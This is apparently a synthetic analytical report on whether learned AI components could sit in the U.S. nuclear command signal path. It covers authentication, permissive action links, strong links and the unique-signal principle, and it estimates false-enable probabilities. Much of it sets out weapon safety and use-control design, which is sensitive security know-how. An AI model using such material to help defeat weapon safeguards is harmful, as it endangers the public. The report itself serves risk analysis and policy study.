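# AI components in the authorized signal path of nuclear command and control

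## How does a decision to use a nuclear weapon become a signal that arms one?

Nuclear command and control is the authority, procedures and equipment a government uses to direct its nuclear weapons and keep anyone else from using them. In the United States, only the President may order their use. The enabling path is the chain of people and machines between the President's order and a detonation. They must confirm that the order came from the President, put it into a message, carry that message to a missile crew, a submarine or a bomber, satisfy the crew that it is genuine, and deliver the required signals to the weapon. Without those signals, the weapon's safety devices keep it inert. An enabling signal indicates to those devices that someone intends to use the weapon.

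Engineers design nuclear weapons to respond only to signals from the enabling path, and not to fire, lightning, stray current or any other input. This does little to protect against a fault inside the path, because the fault can reach the weapon as a valid order. Artificial intelligence bears on this problem if a learned component (software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that people wrote and checked) helps to generate, relay or check the order. Open sources describe no learned component in that role today, though they do outline the American path.

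### Authority and equipment

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its public handbook on nuclear matters, defines nuclear command and control (NC2) as the President's exercise of authority and direction over nuclear weapon operations through established command lines. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the means of exercising that authority. It includes warning sensors, command posts, aircraft, satellites, radios and cryptographic devices, and the department also counts trained personnel and written procedures as part of it. The distinction is therefore between the act of deciding and everything, human or machine, that informs the decision and gives it effect.

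NC3 is large and old. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Pentagon is replacing many of them, and the Congressional Budget Office estimates that sustaining and modernizing NC3 will cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034. Official documents divide NC3 into five functions: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. Most of the enabling path falls under force direction, which in the doctrine of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2020) covers both executing and terminating nuclear orders. The same doctrine calls for centralized control and centralized execution, in contrast to the command of conventional forces, and a nuclear crew has no discretion over whether or when to fire.

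Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, concedes that people in other countries used to find the distinction between nuclear command and control (NC2) and nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) pedantic. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026) argues that the distinction now matters because advanced AI can affect the two in very different ways. A system that summarizes intelligence for the President might change the decision itself, while a component that relays or checks messages might change what reaches the crew after the decision is made. Shanahan expects the gravest risks to come from AI that informs commanders' judgement and shapes what they believe. The enabling path is a narrower subject that fewer people have written about.

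The United States is the natural example because it publishes the most about its system. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) outlines how other states differ. Russia, like the United States, runs a vast Cold War system under a single decision-maker. China has a simpler architecture with less old hardware to work around. India and Pakistan place the decision under collective bodies chaired by their prime ministers, with command hubs close to the political centre. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* acknowledges that North Korea's arrangements are hard to assess. Conclusions about the American chain may therefore not apply to other states, especially where a different body gives the order.

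### From the order to the weapon

The President has the least time to decide when there is warning of an attack. A missile from Russian territory could arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine closer to the coast in perhaps half that. In a separate brief on launch authority, the Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts estimate the President would have less than 10 minutes of this to absorb the information, review the options and choose. He may have far more time in other cases, because bombers can leave their bases and submarines can survive a first strike, which allows him to wait, or because he is considering first use when no attack is under way. In each case he can choose from prepared plans or, if time permits, ask US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which controls the long-range nuclear forces, to prepare another.

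The President then identifies himself to officers at the Pentagon with codes unique to him, which he reportedly carries on a card. Senior officers join a conference at this stage. General Mark Milley, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that the chairman helps authenticate the order and makes sure the President understands its implications. Milley said he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the "chain of command", meaning that he could advise the President but not veto the order.

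The Pentagon and STRATCOM send the order to the forces as an emergency action message, a formatted order that also carries the authorization codes the crews need. Officers in contact with the President can ask him what he means, but a submarine crew has little more than the message.

The order can travel by land lines and undersea cables, relay aircraft, and military and commercial satellites, according to the Department of Defense, which expects nuclear effects to disrupt some of these routes for minutes to hours. If an attack destroys the command centres at the Pentagon and STRATCOM, two types of aircraft can take over. One, the E-6B, can relay orders to submarines, bombers and missile control centres, and can launch land-based missiles as a backup to the crews on the ground. This redundancy makes a legitimate order more likely to arrive, but it also increases the number of places that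 handle an order in a form the forces will accept.

A June 2020 STRATCOM instruction on testing nuclear weapon systems, which the Nautilus Institute obtained through a freedom-of-information request, outlines the next steps. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) quotes its timeline from message transmission to weapon release. The crew receives the message, decodes it, validates it, carries out authentication and verification procedures, and operates the permissive action links (coded locks on the weapon) where the weapon has them. Authentication checks that a message came from its stated source and that nobody altered it. Validation is the wider judgement that the message is authentic, correctly formed and one to act on.

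Enabling signals go to the weapon only after that. Its safety devices, called strong links, open only for a fixed pattern that is unlikely to occur by chance. In a modern American weapon, one strong link responds to a signal of human intent and another to evidence that the weapon is on its proper flight path. *Nuclear Surety*, another chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook, requires a person to enter the information for the intent signal and forbids designers to store it in the weapon. Equipment then converts the entry into the pattern that the strong link accepts. The details and order of these last steps vary between missiles, submarines and bombers.

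### Source, authority and purpose

A crew that acts on a launch order relies on three conditions: the message came from the source it names, that source had the authority to give the order, and the signals result from someone's intent to use this weapon rather than from an accident. Different people and devices check each condition.

Authentication checks where a message came from, mostly by using codes and cryptography. The National Security Agency certifies the software, including keys, codes and algorithms, that it supplies for its own equipment in nuclear systems.

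The Congressional Research Service derives the President's sole authority to order a nuclear strike from his constitutional role as Commander in Chief. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) adds federal statutes, such as the one that lets the President direct civilian agencies to hand over weapons to the military. On either account, the President needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule him. Former STRATCOM commander Robert Kehler has written that officers must obey orders that are legal and come from competent authority. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead more often to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. But the crew at the far end of the chain of command cannot observe any of this, and infers that the order is authorized because the message carries codes that only an authorized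 order should release.

Whether a message passes authentication is separate from whether the President authorized it. An officer with access to genuine codes could send a message that passes authentication even though no President ordered it. Noise could also corrupt a real order in transit, causing it to fail authentication.

The Department of Defense's surety standards, which the Department of the Air Force (2023) repeats in its design criteria, treat deliberate and inadvertent acts separately. One standard requires positive measures to prevent deliberate prearming, arming, launching or releasing of a weapon except on a proper order. Another requires positive measures to prevent the same events from happening inadvertently, both in normal conditions and in credible accidents. The two threats need different engineering, because an electrical surge might bypass a coded lock that stops a thief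 without the code, and a thief who can supply the right signal may still open a switch that withstands any surge. The measures nevertheless affect one another, and a Department of Defense manual forbids decisions about safety, security or control that disregard the effect on the other two.

On the enabling path, each step also relies on the one before it. The crew treats an authentic message as evidence of authority, and the designers of the weapon's safety devices treat a correct input from the crew as evidence of intent. The devices can test only whether the right signal has arrived, not whether a President gave an order. If an error early in the chain leaves the message looking authentic, no later step checks for it independently, so catching it depends on a person noticing that something is wrong.

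### Use control

Use control is the collection of measures that permit authorized use of a nuclear weapon and protect against deliberate unauthorized use. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) expressly ties the term to the standard on deliberate acts and says the measures are meant to "prevent or delay" unauthorized use. Delay helps because it gives security forces time to recover a weapon. Some of the measures are procedures, such as the rule that no one may be alone with a weapon, and others are hardware. Submarine and land-based missile crews cannot launch without a code from outside, and bomber crews need one before they can use their bombs or cruise missiles.

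The best-known piece of hardware is the permissive action link, a device in or attached to a nuclear weapon system that prevents arming or launching until someone enters a prescribed code or combination. A person who steals the weapon, or a crew that decides to use it without orders, lacks the code. Like any combination lock, the device can check only whether the code is right, not how the user got it. Not every American weapon system has every use-control feature.

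Two other features described in the Department of Defense's chapter show how designers have divided work between people and machines. The command disablement system lets personnel render a warhead inoperable without violence, and a human must start it. The active protection system senses an attempt to get at critical components and automatically destroys or damages those components. Some American weapons therefore already contain a system that, in a limited sense, assesses a situation and acts on its own, but it can only take a weapon out of use. According to the same chapter, a human must provide the signal of intent, which brings a weapon closer to detonation.

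### Always and never

All these arrangements serve what insiders call the always/never rule. A nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the President has authorized it, and must never detonate in any other environment or for any other reason. The enabling path can break the "never" half through a false enable, in which it delivers an enabling signal that the weapon accepts although nobody gave a legitimate order. It can break the "always" half through a false deny, in which a legitimate order fails to get through or the equipment or crew rejects it.

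The Department of Defense treats safety as distinct from reliability. Reliability is the probability that a weapon performs as its designers intended, while safety depends on how things fail and relies mostly on passive features that need no power or human help. For the weapon, the "never" requirement limits the probability of a premature nuclear detonation to one in a billion over its lifetime in normal environments and one in a million in an accident. Both limits apply before the weapon receives its enabling signals. The Air Force also sets numerical limits on the inadvertent activation of critical functions. A mistaken order that is properly transmitted does not count as inadvertent activation, and figures for accidents do not estimate how often such an order might occur.

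STRATCOM also measures the "always" half along the chain, including the people in it. The instruction that Hayes analyses defines the reliability of command and control procedures as the probability that crews receive a valid message and then perform every action needed to commit a weapon. The military services estimate that probability from tests and report it each year. For one airborne link to the missile fields, 99 per cent connectivity over 12 months counts as fully satisfactory and anything below 96 per cent as unacceptable, but the results are secret.

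Hayes points to a gap in this arithmetic. Planners estimate the chance that a weapon reaches its target by multiplying its chance of surviving an enemy strike before launch, its own reliability, and its chance of penetrating defences and clearing terrain. They leave out the reliability of the crews and messages, as well as any doubt about whether someone issued the order properly, since the calculation assumes a correct order. The definitions in the instruction support both points. Hayes also suggests that the resulting numbers may give presidents false confidence and make them readier to use nuclear weapons. He has no direct evidence for this, and a document on test procedures is unlikely to provide any. The instruction does establish that the military already treats human crews as parts with a measurable failure rate. A proposal to replace or assist one of those parts with software could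 invite a direct comparison of rates, but the rate STRATCOM has defined only measures success in acting on valid orders, not in rejecting invalid ones.

### Written rules and trained software

The signal path already includes software, so AI would not be the first automation in it. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) covers any software that handles data used to authorize the use of a nuclear weapon, to aim, arm, launch, release, or monitor the weapon, or to return it to a safe state. The manual treats programmable chips and logic permanently built into hardware the same way. Program offices must document how the software meets the criteria, and an organization independent of the developer must verify this where the Air Force Safety Center requires it.

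In conventional software of this kind, people write the rules. For example, a relay program might discard any message that fails its integrity check. A reviewer can read that rule, judge whether it is right, and test the program against it. In a learned component, an algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers until the program performs well on examples, and those numbers determine how it handles a new message. A reviewer can inspect every number and still not find the rule the component follows. Testing shows how the component behaves on the tested cases, but reviewers can only infer how it will behave on cases unlike them.

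The field tends to use "AI" for both rule-based programs and machine learning, which hides the difference between them. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that automation and artificial intelligence have been integral to nuclear systems for decades, and they count rule-based programs and expert systems as AI. Their example from missile warning is a rule-based system that identifies a launch and its trajectory and passes the result to human operators for validation. They also describe Pathfinder, a newer tool at North American Aerospace Defense Command that fuses data from more than 300 sensors into one picture, which they classify as machine learning. Both systems are used for warning and are not on the path that an order takes to a weapon. The long history of rule-based systems is no evidence that machine learning would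 be safe on that path.

Mishra and Reiner contrast machine learning with deterministic systems, in which the same input always produces the same output, and report that security planners have favoured systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. A trained network with fixed weights can also be deterministic, but a reviewer may still be unable to predict its answer to an untested input. The property that matters here is traceability, meaning that a person can follow the output back to a rule that another person chose.

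Older systems can also be hard to explain in practice. General John Hyten, then commander of STRATCOM, told Congress in 2019 that in 27 months he had never lost connectivity with the nuclear forces, and that he could not effectively explain why. Engineers had built the system some 50 years earlier, over pathways and structures that nobody would choose today. His difficulty came from the system's age and accumulated complexity, but people had written its rules, and an engineer with enough patience and the right documents could in principle recover them. A learned component may have no written rule to recover, and the standards for software on the path date from a time when certifiers could expect one. In June 2025 the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025) announced that the Air Force Safety Center was rewriting its software manual.

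## What does the incompatibility principle protect against, and what does it assume?

Strong links are the last devices on the enabling path, and they can keep a weapon safe in an accident even if the software before them fails. Each is a mechanical switch that blocks arming energy until it receives its unique signal, a fixed pattern. The incompatibility principle requires this signal to be unlike anything accidents or ordinary equipment could produce. It protects the weapon against signals from any source other than the intended one, and it assumes that the intended source sends the unique signal only when someone means to use the weapon.

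### Goldsboro

In early American weapons the nuclear material was a separate piece that the crew inserted shortly before use, so a crash before then could set off the conventional explosive but not cause a nuclear explosion. From the late 1950s manufacturers sealed the nuclear material inside. This made weapons easier to maintain and quicker to use, but it meant relying on switches to keep electrical energy away from the detonators. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes two common kinds. A small motor turned the ready/safe switch when a crew member flipped a control in the aircraft, while other devices closed when they sensed the acceleration or air pressure of a real drop.

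On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and its two bombs fell out. One broke up on impact, and the other came down on its parachute with little damage. Parker Jones, an engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, reviewed the accident in a 1969 memo that Weaver quotes. He found that the break-up and fall had damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on the bomb with the parachute, leaving only the ready/safe switch to keep the firing signal from the explosives. Jones did not trust that switch either, because shorted wires and human error had left others like it enabled in flight. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) reprints the Defense Department's public summary, which records the open parachute and the absence of an explosion but leaves out the switches.

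According to Donnell, the accident mattered because a bomb falling out of a disintegrating aircraft meets essentially the same conditions as one that a crew drops on purpose. Better sensors of acceleration or altitude would therefore not have solved the problem. Only the crew's drop is intentional, so Sandia looked for a signal that would convey that intent and that an accident would be extremely unlikely to mimic.

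In 1968 Sandia formed a safety department, which tested components in fires and other harsh conditions. Designers had assumed, for example, that a short circuit to ground would leave the weapon a dud. According to Weaver, the tests showed that circuit boards could melt and short to other places, wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and impact or stray signals could force switches closed. The engineers concluded that they could not predict how ordinary equipment would behave in an accident, and that a safe design should not depend on such predictions.

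### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

The design philosophy that followed has three principles. Isolation means putting a barrier between the parts that cause a detonation and any energy that could set them off. Incompatibility means that the energy and information used to operate the weapon must differ from anything that could occur inadvertently. Inoperability means that a part the weapon needs to detonate must fail permanently before the barrier fails.

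The principles depend on one another. A barrier with no opening would be safe but would make the weapon useless, so designers put strong links in it as gateways. A gateway that opened for ordinary electrical power would be little better than the old ready/safe switch. Some fires are hot enough to destroy any barrier, so designers also include a weak link, a necessary part that fails at a lower temperature. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) compares it to the small tube in a sprinkler head, which has to melt long before the steel around it does.

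Donnell divides incompatibility into energy and information. As an example of energy incompatibility, Wolfgang says designers should avoid a standard commercial supply voltage, because a weapon might easily come into contact with one. The unique signal provides information incompatibility. Each pulse in it may be ordinary, and the protection comes from the order in which the pulses arrive.

Wolfgang calls isolation the first among equals. Brewer (2018), in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, starts from incompatibility, because designers cannot decide what to keep out until they know how intended use differs from everything else. Brewer's order is more useful for faults in the enabling path. When a valid signal arrives by mistake, the strong link opens as designed and nothing gets hot enough to destroy the weak link. Isolation and inoperability then provide no protection,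 so the outcome depends on whether the signal really indicated intent.

*The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Mueller, Spray and Cooper, 1992) compares a strong link to a maze with no way back. The signal is a sequence of events, each of one of two types. Each correct event advances the mechanism one step, and any wrong event locks it in a safe position. Inputs that the mechanism does not recognize as either type have no effect. Individual events are easy to produce, and the designers do not try to prevent an accident from producing them. They rely on the low chance that an accident produces the whole sequence without a mistake.

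Unlike a lock's combination, the pattern that operates a strong link does not need to be secret. Mueller and colleagues describe it as usually fixed and unclassified, because it guards against fires and short circuits rather than people who might learn it. They treat safety and security separately throughout. The seals on an operator's console, for instance, are meant to stop a "friendly fiddler", not a determined adversary. Use control is meant to keep out people who lack authority.

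### A channel with no knowledge of the signal

The signal from the operator to the strong link may pass through aircraft wiring, computers, connectors and missile electronics. To show that this equipment was safe in every accident, engineers would have to analyse and test each part, and repeat the work after every modification. Mueller and colleagues judge that this would be prohibitively expensive for the initial design alone. They call the equipment's behaviour in accidents "unknown and unknowable", and warn that this does not mean it is random. The layout of a cable or the logic of a program makes some outputs more likely than others, in ways that nobody can list in advance.

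Under the incompatibility principle, nobody has to design, analyse or test the channel for safe behaviour in accidents, as long as nothing in it contains information about the correct pattern. Only the source of the signal and the strong link have to respond predictably. A damaged channel may emit many kinds of signals, but it is no more likely than any other stray source to emit the right sequence. This saves a great deal of work and allows a mechanical switch to protect a weapon connected to equipment that the switch's designers have never seen.

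The saving requires the channel to carry each event separately, store no part of the correct pattern, and treat every event the same way regardless of its position. *Mathematical Aspects of Unique Signal Assessment* (Cooper, 2002) illustrates the first requirement with an analogy from Cooper's colleague Stan Spray. Suppose the word "Albuquerque", sent by telephone, triggers some critical action. A crossed line might deliver that word by chance, because people say it in conversation. If the sender instead makes eleven calls, one for each letter, the lines would have to cross eleven times and deliver the right letter each time.

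Digital equipment makes the rules harder to keep. A simple wire can carry only one pulse at a time, but a computer can store a whole sequence, pack it into one message and release it in a single step. Engineers have an incentive to do this for efficiency, but one fault can then release the whole sequence, which would otherwise take a long series of coincidences. Mueller and colleagues therefore restrict processors in the channel to translating one event at a time from one format to another, and allow error correction on the same terms. In 1989 Sandia's directors issued a formal policy of separate transmission, partly so that nobody would need to analyse how the communication system performs in an accident.

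The same rule applies to equipment that checks the signal, because a device that can recognize the correct signal may be as hazardous as one built to send it. The obvious way to confirm that the signal arrived correctly is to compare it with a stored copy. Mueller and colleagues object that in an accident the stored copy could become a source of the signal. Cooper describes a partial remedy in which the equipment compares scrambled versions that are hard to turn back into the original. He remains uneasy because nobody can know every way to unscramble them.

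Mueller and colleagues recommend that the source of the signal store its pattern in a separate object, such as a key, that stays outside the system until a person needs to insert it. They reject designs that rely on circuits or algorithms to detect and block a mistaken entry, because these could also fail in an accident. Their basic premise is that once someone has inserted the signal, that safety subsystem no longer provides protection. They warn that a carelessly designed source could undermine the rest of the scheme.

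Cooper reports that attempts over thirty years to improve on the concept failed and often made matters worse. In his examples, outside designers added software checks or generated the signal by algorithm, and the added complexity hid the resulting faults. Cooper helped to develop the unique signal, so he is not neutral. But he worked through the logic of each design, and in several cases the designers had claimed extremely small failure probabilities by counting only the faults they had thought of.

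### What the one-in-a-billion figure covers

The numerical limits date from the same period. According to Weaver, one early Defense Department study assumed that the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters, and recommended a maximum annual probability of one in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 for atomic bombs. By the late 1960s, agencies were calculating risk in different ways, and it was often unclear whether a figure applied to one weapon or all of them, or to a year or a lifetime. Carl Walske, chair of the Military Liaison Committee, which set requirements for weapon programmes, settled these questions in a letter of March 1968.

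Walske's letter set two limits that still apply to the probability of a premature detonation, one in a billion in normal environments and one in a million per accident. According to the conditions Wolfgang quotes, the limits cover detonations "due to bomb (warhead) component malfunctions" when the weapon receives no input signals except specified ones, such as monitoring signals. They hold only until the weapon receives its prearm signal or, in the Department of Defense's current wording, its enabling signals.

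Suppose a crew receives an order that passes every check but that no President gave. The crew enters the signal of intent and launches, and the weapon works as designed. The weapon has met both limits even if it detonates over its target, so the limits can be met no matter how often source errors occur.

Brewer lists one further limit, on the probability of an unintended detonation on the way to the target, before the firing system arms. Designers place arming as close to the target as they reliably can. The limit is one in a thousand for bombs and one in ten thousand for missile warheads. It seems to extend some protection past the enabling signals, but it does not address whether the weapon should have been sent.

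All these figures are also weaker evidence than they look because, according to Brewer, Sandia asserts them based on the design and cannot prove them by testing.

### Adding source error to chance

Suppose the unique signal consists of *n* independent events, each with two equally likely outcomes. The probability that one stray stimulus matches the whole pattern is then 2⁻ⁿ. For *n* = 24, the length Cooper gives for modern signals, this is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 17 million.

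Now let *s* be the probability that the authorized source sends the signal without a legitimate order. Take both probabilities over the same period, and assume that one stray stimulus reaches the strong link in that time. The probability of a false enable is

P = *s* + (1 − *s*) × 2⁻ⁿ,

which is very nearly *s* + 2⁻ⁿ when *s* is small. No public source gives a value for *s*. The table uses 10⁻⁴ purely as an illustration.

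| Events in the pattern | Chance match alone | Total if *s* = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 24 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0006 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 48 | 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.0000 × 10⁻⁴ |

Lengthening the pattern from 12 events to 24 removes most of the risk. Going from 24 to 48 makes a chance match 17 million times less likely but lowers the total risk by only 0.06 per cent, because at 24 events *s* is already about 1,700 times larger than the probability of a chance match. A pattern longer than 24 events would be worth having only if the source erred less often than about once in 17 million.

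Cooper's mathematics is more careful than this in several ways, and he says explicitly that designers cannot claim a probability as low as 2⁻ⁿ. One problem is bias, because a damaged circuit may produce one type of event more often than the other. Designers can deal with this by using patterns with equal numbers of each type. If the events are independent, any bias then makes a match less likely. For example, a source that produces the first type with probability *p* matches a pattern of two events, one of each type, with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which has its maximum of one quarter when *p* is one half.

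Dependence between events is harder to handle. In many machines one event affects the next, and such a machine may happen to favour the right pattern. To allow for this, Cooper gives an illustrative range of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ for a 24-event signal, and warns against reading much precision into it. The upper end is about 400 times higher than 2⁻²⁴. At that end, with *s* at 10⁻⁴, the total would be 1.25 × 10⁻⁴, and the source would still account for four-fifths of it.

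An accident can also bypass the pattern by breaking the strong link mechanically or by letting electricity past it. Cooper adds the probabilities of these routes to the chance of a match, so the total risk for one safety subsystem is always higher than the chance of a match alone. Sandia's target for the whole subsystem is a failure probability below 10⁻³ per accident, which is much less demanding than the figure for the pattern. In a severe accident, physical bypass of a single strong link could therefore be more likely than a source error with a probability of 10⁻⁴. Cooper quotes an older warning that a tiny calculated probability shows only that "the system is not going to fail by the ways considered".

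To get from 10⁻³ to the required one in a million, designers use two subsystems, each with its own strong link and its own pattern. They can multiply the two probabilities only if the subsystems fail independently, so Sandia uses different designers and different operating principles for each. A mistaken order removes that independence because the crew enters the signal of intent and the missile then flies, which gives the second strong link real evidence of flight. An accident has to defeat both strong links, so its probability falls to 10⁻⁶, but a source error opens both, so its probability remains *s*. If *s* is 10⁻⁴, it is a hundred times the limit per accident.

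Cooper reports that Sandia's safety staff long argued for two separate signals of human intent, one for each strong link, because an accident can produce conditions that resemble a flight. A second intent signal would strengthen protection against accidents, but it would do little against a false order if the same crew entered both signals in response to it.

### What remains against an AI component

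The incompatibility principle gives no protection against an AI component that holds the unique signal and can release it, because a strong link tests only the signal and not the reason for it. It also gives no protection against a component whose output can lead whoever holds the signal to use it. For example, a component further up the path might help to write or check the launch order without ever handling the unique signal. If the crew believes a false order, they will enter the genuine signal in good faith.

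A relay between the operator and the weapon is different, provided it neither stores the signal nor can derive it. If such a relay malfunctions while nobody is sending a signal, it can produce stray events, but the first wrong one locks the strong link, so the relay cannot find the pattern by trial and error. If it corrupts a genuine signal, the weapon stays safe and a legitimate order fails. Most of the relay's errors therefore lead to a false deny, and the principle protects against a faulty relay as it does against a damaged cable.

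A learned component could lose this protection in ways that a cable could not. Mueller and colleagues aim for a design in which no unintended source is more likely to produce the correct pattern than a random one, and any regular tendencies in a source make that pattern less likely. Training a component on recordings of genuine signals would instead bias it towards the correct pattern. Because the pattern is usually fixed, the bias would keep making a match more likely for as long as the weapon used that pattern. Neither 2⁻ⁿ nor Cooper's wider range would then describe the chance of a match.

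Engineers with good intentions are most likely to cause this through error correction. Many learned models repair a damaged sequence by predicting the next element from the earlier ones. This would improve reliability on a noisy link, and the improvement would show up in reliability tests. But a relay that can fill in a missing event from its context contains some information about the pattern, and it treats events differently according to their position. That breaks two of Sandia's three rules for the channel, even if no engineer deliberately stored the signal.

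Inspectors cannot search a trained network for a stored pattern as they could a conventional program, so a claim that a learned relay holds no knowledge of the signal would have to rest on how engineers built and trained it. They could keep genuine signals out of the training data and build the relay to receive one event at a time and retain nothing from earlier events. These limits would best preserve the protection, but they would leave the relay with almost nothing to do that needs learning, since it may only sort each event into one of two types.

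Weaver suggests applying the lessons of weapon safety to command and control by adding more features that fail safe without hampering legitimate messages. The strong link would be hard to copy there. It can require one fixed pattern because the pattern only has to convey that someone intends to use the weapon. A President's order also has to specify what to do, which varies with the circumstances, so a check on whether the order is genuine and intended has to accept many different messages.

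## Where could a learned component sit between the order and the weapon?

Software on the enabling path can write an order, carry it or check it. A generator turns a decision into a formatted order, or triggers the release of the codes and signals that go with it. A relay moves the order towards the forces, and may also choose routes, manage radio frequencies and repair damaged messages. A validator checks whether a message, or the person giving it, is genuine. Each role needs different access, which largely determines whether a component's errors cause a false enable, a false deny or both.

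### The boundary with warning and decision support

Most writing about AI and nuclear weapons concerns systems that act before the President decides. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), divides the possible uses in NC3 into reliable communication, early warning, decision support and automated retaliatory launch. It gives the most pages to early warning, which, like decision support, influences the order but does not transmit it.

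*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, by the security researcher Herbert Lin, describes a false alarm in November 1979, which happened when someone loaded a training tape into an operational American command computer. Lin thinks an AI that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because a realistic tape supplies the same data as a real attack. If a President had ordered a launch on that warning, the order would have been mistaken but legitimate, so delivering it would not have been a false enable.

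Some software could count as either decision support or part of the signal path. Hruby and Miller imagine a system that selects targets just before launch from live sensor data. If it offers the President a choice of targets, it supports his decision, but if it fills in the targets after he has decided, it writes part of the order. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, who was responsible for arms control on the National Security Council, describes a President approving one broad option, after which autonomous weapons already in the region attack targets he has not individually approved. Vaddi is thinking some 30 years ahead, and says that no American nuclear delivery system works this way now.

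Officials tend to rule out AI only for the decision to use nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, tells ChinaTalk that it is "profoundly wrong" to call for no AI in NC3. He wants AI throughout the system, as long as the President decides on nuclear use. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara of the Air Force similarly said at a 2025 symposium that a human, the President, would always make the decision, according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). This rule protects the decision but still allows AI in the enabling path, as well as in maintenance and logistics, even though a fault on that path could produce an order that no President gave.

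### Generators

A generator that only drafts orders needs the decision and the required format as input. Officers would compare the draft with what the President said and add the codes themselves. The most serious error would be a well-formed order for the wrong plan. If the officers missed it, the crews would receive a message that passed every check but ordered an attack the President had not chosen. The generator could also cause a false deny by producing no order, or one that the crews reject as malformed.

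A generator that can release the codes is much more dangerous, because its output passes authentication whether or not anyone gave an order. A launch still requires the crew to act on the message, but they have little reason to doubt one that authenticates.

The closest thing to a generator in the public literature is conventional automation. Saltini and colleagues list "pre-programmed emergency action message composition systems" among the technologies in modern NC3, and say these can rapidly produce authenticated command signals once a human has decided. The term "pre-programmed" suggests written rules rather than training. The evidence is thin. The passage cites two general books on nuclear strategy and command, the newer from 2013, and Saltini and colleagues acknowledge that they had to infer some details because so much is classified.

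A learned component would add little to this task. The military defines the valid formats in advance, so a rule-based program can fill them in exactly. Lin points out that nuclear staffs almost certainly use word processors that complete words automatically, and calls this use of AI entirely uncontroversial. The writer or a reader can correct a wrong completion in a report, but a plausible wrong completion in a launch order might turn it into a different valid order.

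Other proposals would give AI a larger role. Hruby and Miller describe "assured launch", in which an AI system controls the sequence and timing of a launch against preplanned targets, with or without human involvement. It might serve as a backup if a human-controlled system behaves unexpectedly, or offer a way out if something goes wrong. They give three reasons why a state might want automated retaliation:

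- An attack might kill the leader, or cut him off, before he can order a response.
- An attack might destroy the weapons before they can launch.
- War might move too fast for people to respond in time.

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automated retaliation system, because it feared losing its leadership. Concerned about speed, the military educators Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an American system based on AI, "with predetermined response decisions", that would detect an attack, decide and direct the forces. Hruby and Miller judge automated retaliatory launch to be the riskiest use of AI in NC3, and they see significant risks even with a human in the loop.

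Lin writes that no serious proposal has emerged to let a computer make the actual decision to launch. Lowther and McGiffin's proposal is somewhat at odds with that claim, because people would choose the responses in advance but the system would decide when to carry them out.

Hruby and Miller also report that James Winnefeld, a retired admiral, has suggested a different way to deal with the loss of the leadership. While missiles appeared to be in flight, the President would decide what the forces should do if the missiles exploded and killed him. The forces would carry out his wishes only after several nuclear explosions had been confirmed and some hours had passed. This leaves the choice with the President and removes the pressure to respond at once. Someone or something must still establish that the conditions hold. A learned component with that job would act as a generator, because its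 finding would turn a conditional order into a live one.

### Relays

The clearest official proposal for AI on the enabling path is to use it to relay messages. At the 2025 symposium, Major General Ty Neuman, who directed strategic plans at Air Force Global Strike Command, said AI should find the fastest and most secure path for a message from the "National Command Authority to a shooter", meaning from the President to the nuclear forces. He expected signals to travel in a hundred different directions over a network that an enemy had partly compromised, and said a human operator could not tell which paths were safe. Saltini and colleagues make much the same argument, adding that people cannot reroute information at machine speed during an attack.

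Hruby and Miller explain that a learned system could add to the military's existing spare routes by continuously monitoring the network, picking the best route at any moment, and setting up new ones as needed. They think this would probably be stabilizing. Both American and Russian doctrine allow for a nuclear response to attacks on critical infrastructure, and a state whose network recovers quickly has less reason to escalate.

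The idea seems to have gained attention fairly recently. *Machine Learning Systems in Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Architecture* (Falcone, 2019), a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, describes the "transport" component that carries decisions to missiles, submarines and aircraft. But it proposes using machine learning to recognize incoming missiles, track mobile launchers and support decisions.

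A relay needs information about the state of the network and control over where messages go, but it does not need to read the messages or hold any keys. In ordinary cryptographic authentication, the sender uses a secret key to compute a short tag from the message, and the receiver checks that the tag matches the message. If the tag is *t* bits long, a relay without the key has about a 2⁻ᵗ chance of guessing a valid tag for a message it has altered or invented, so for practical purposes it cannot forge an order. It can still withhold an order, delay it until it is useless, or send it to the wrong place, each of which is a false deny.

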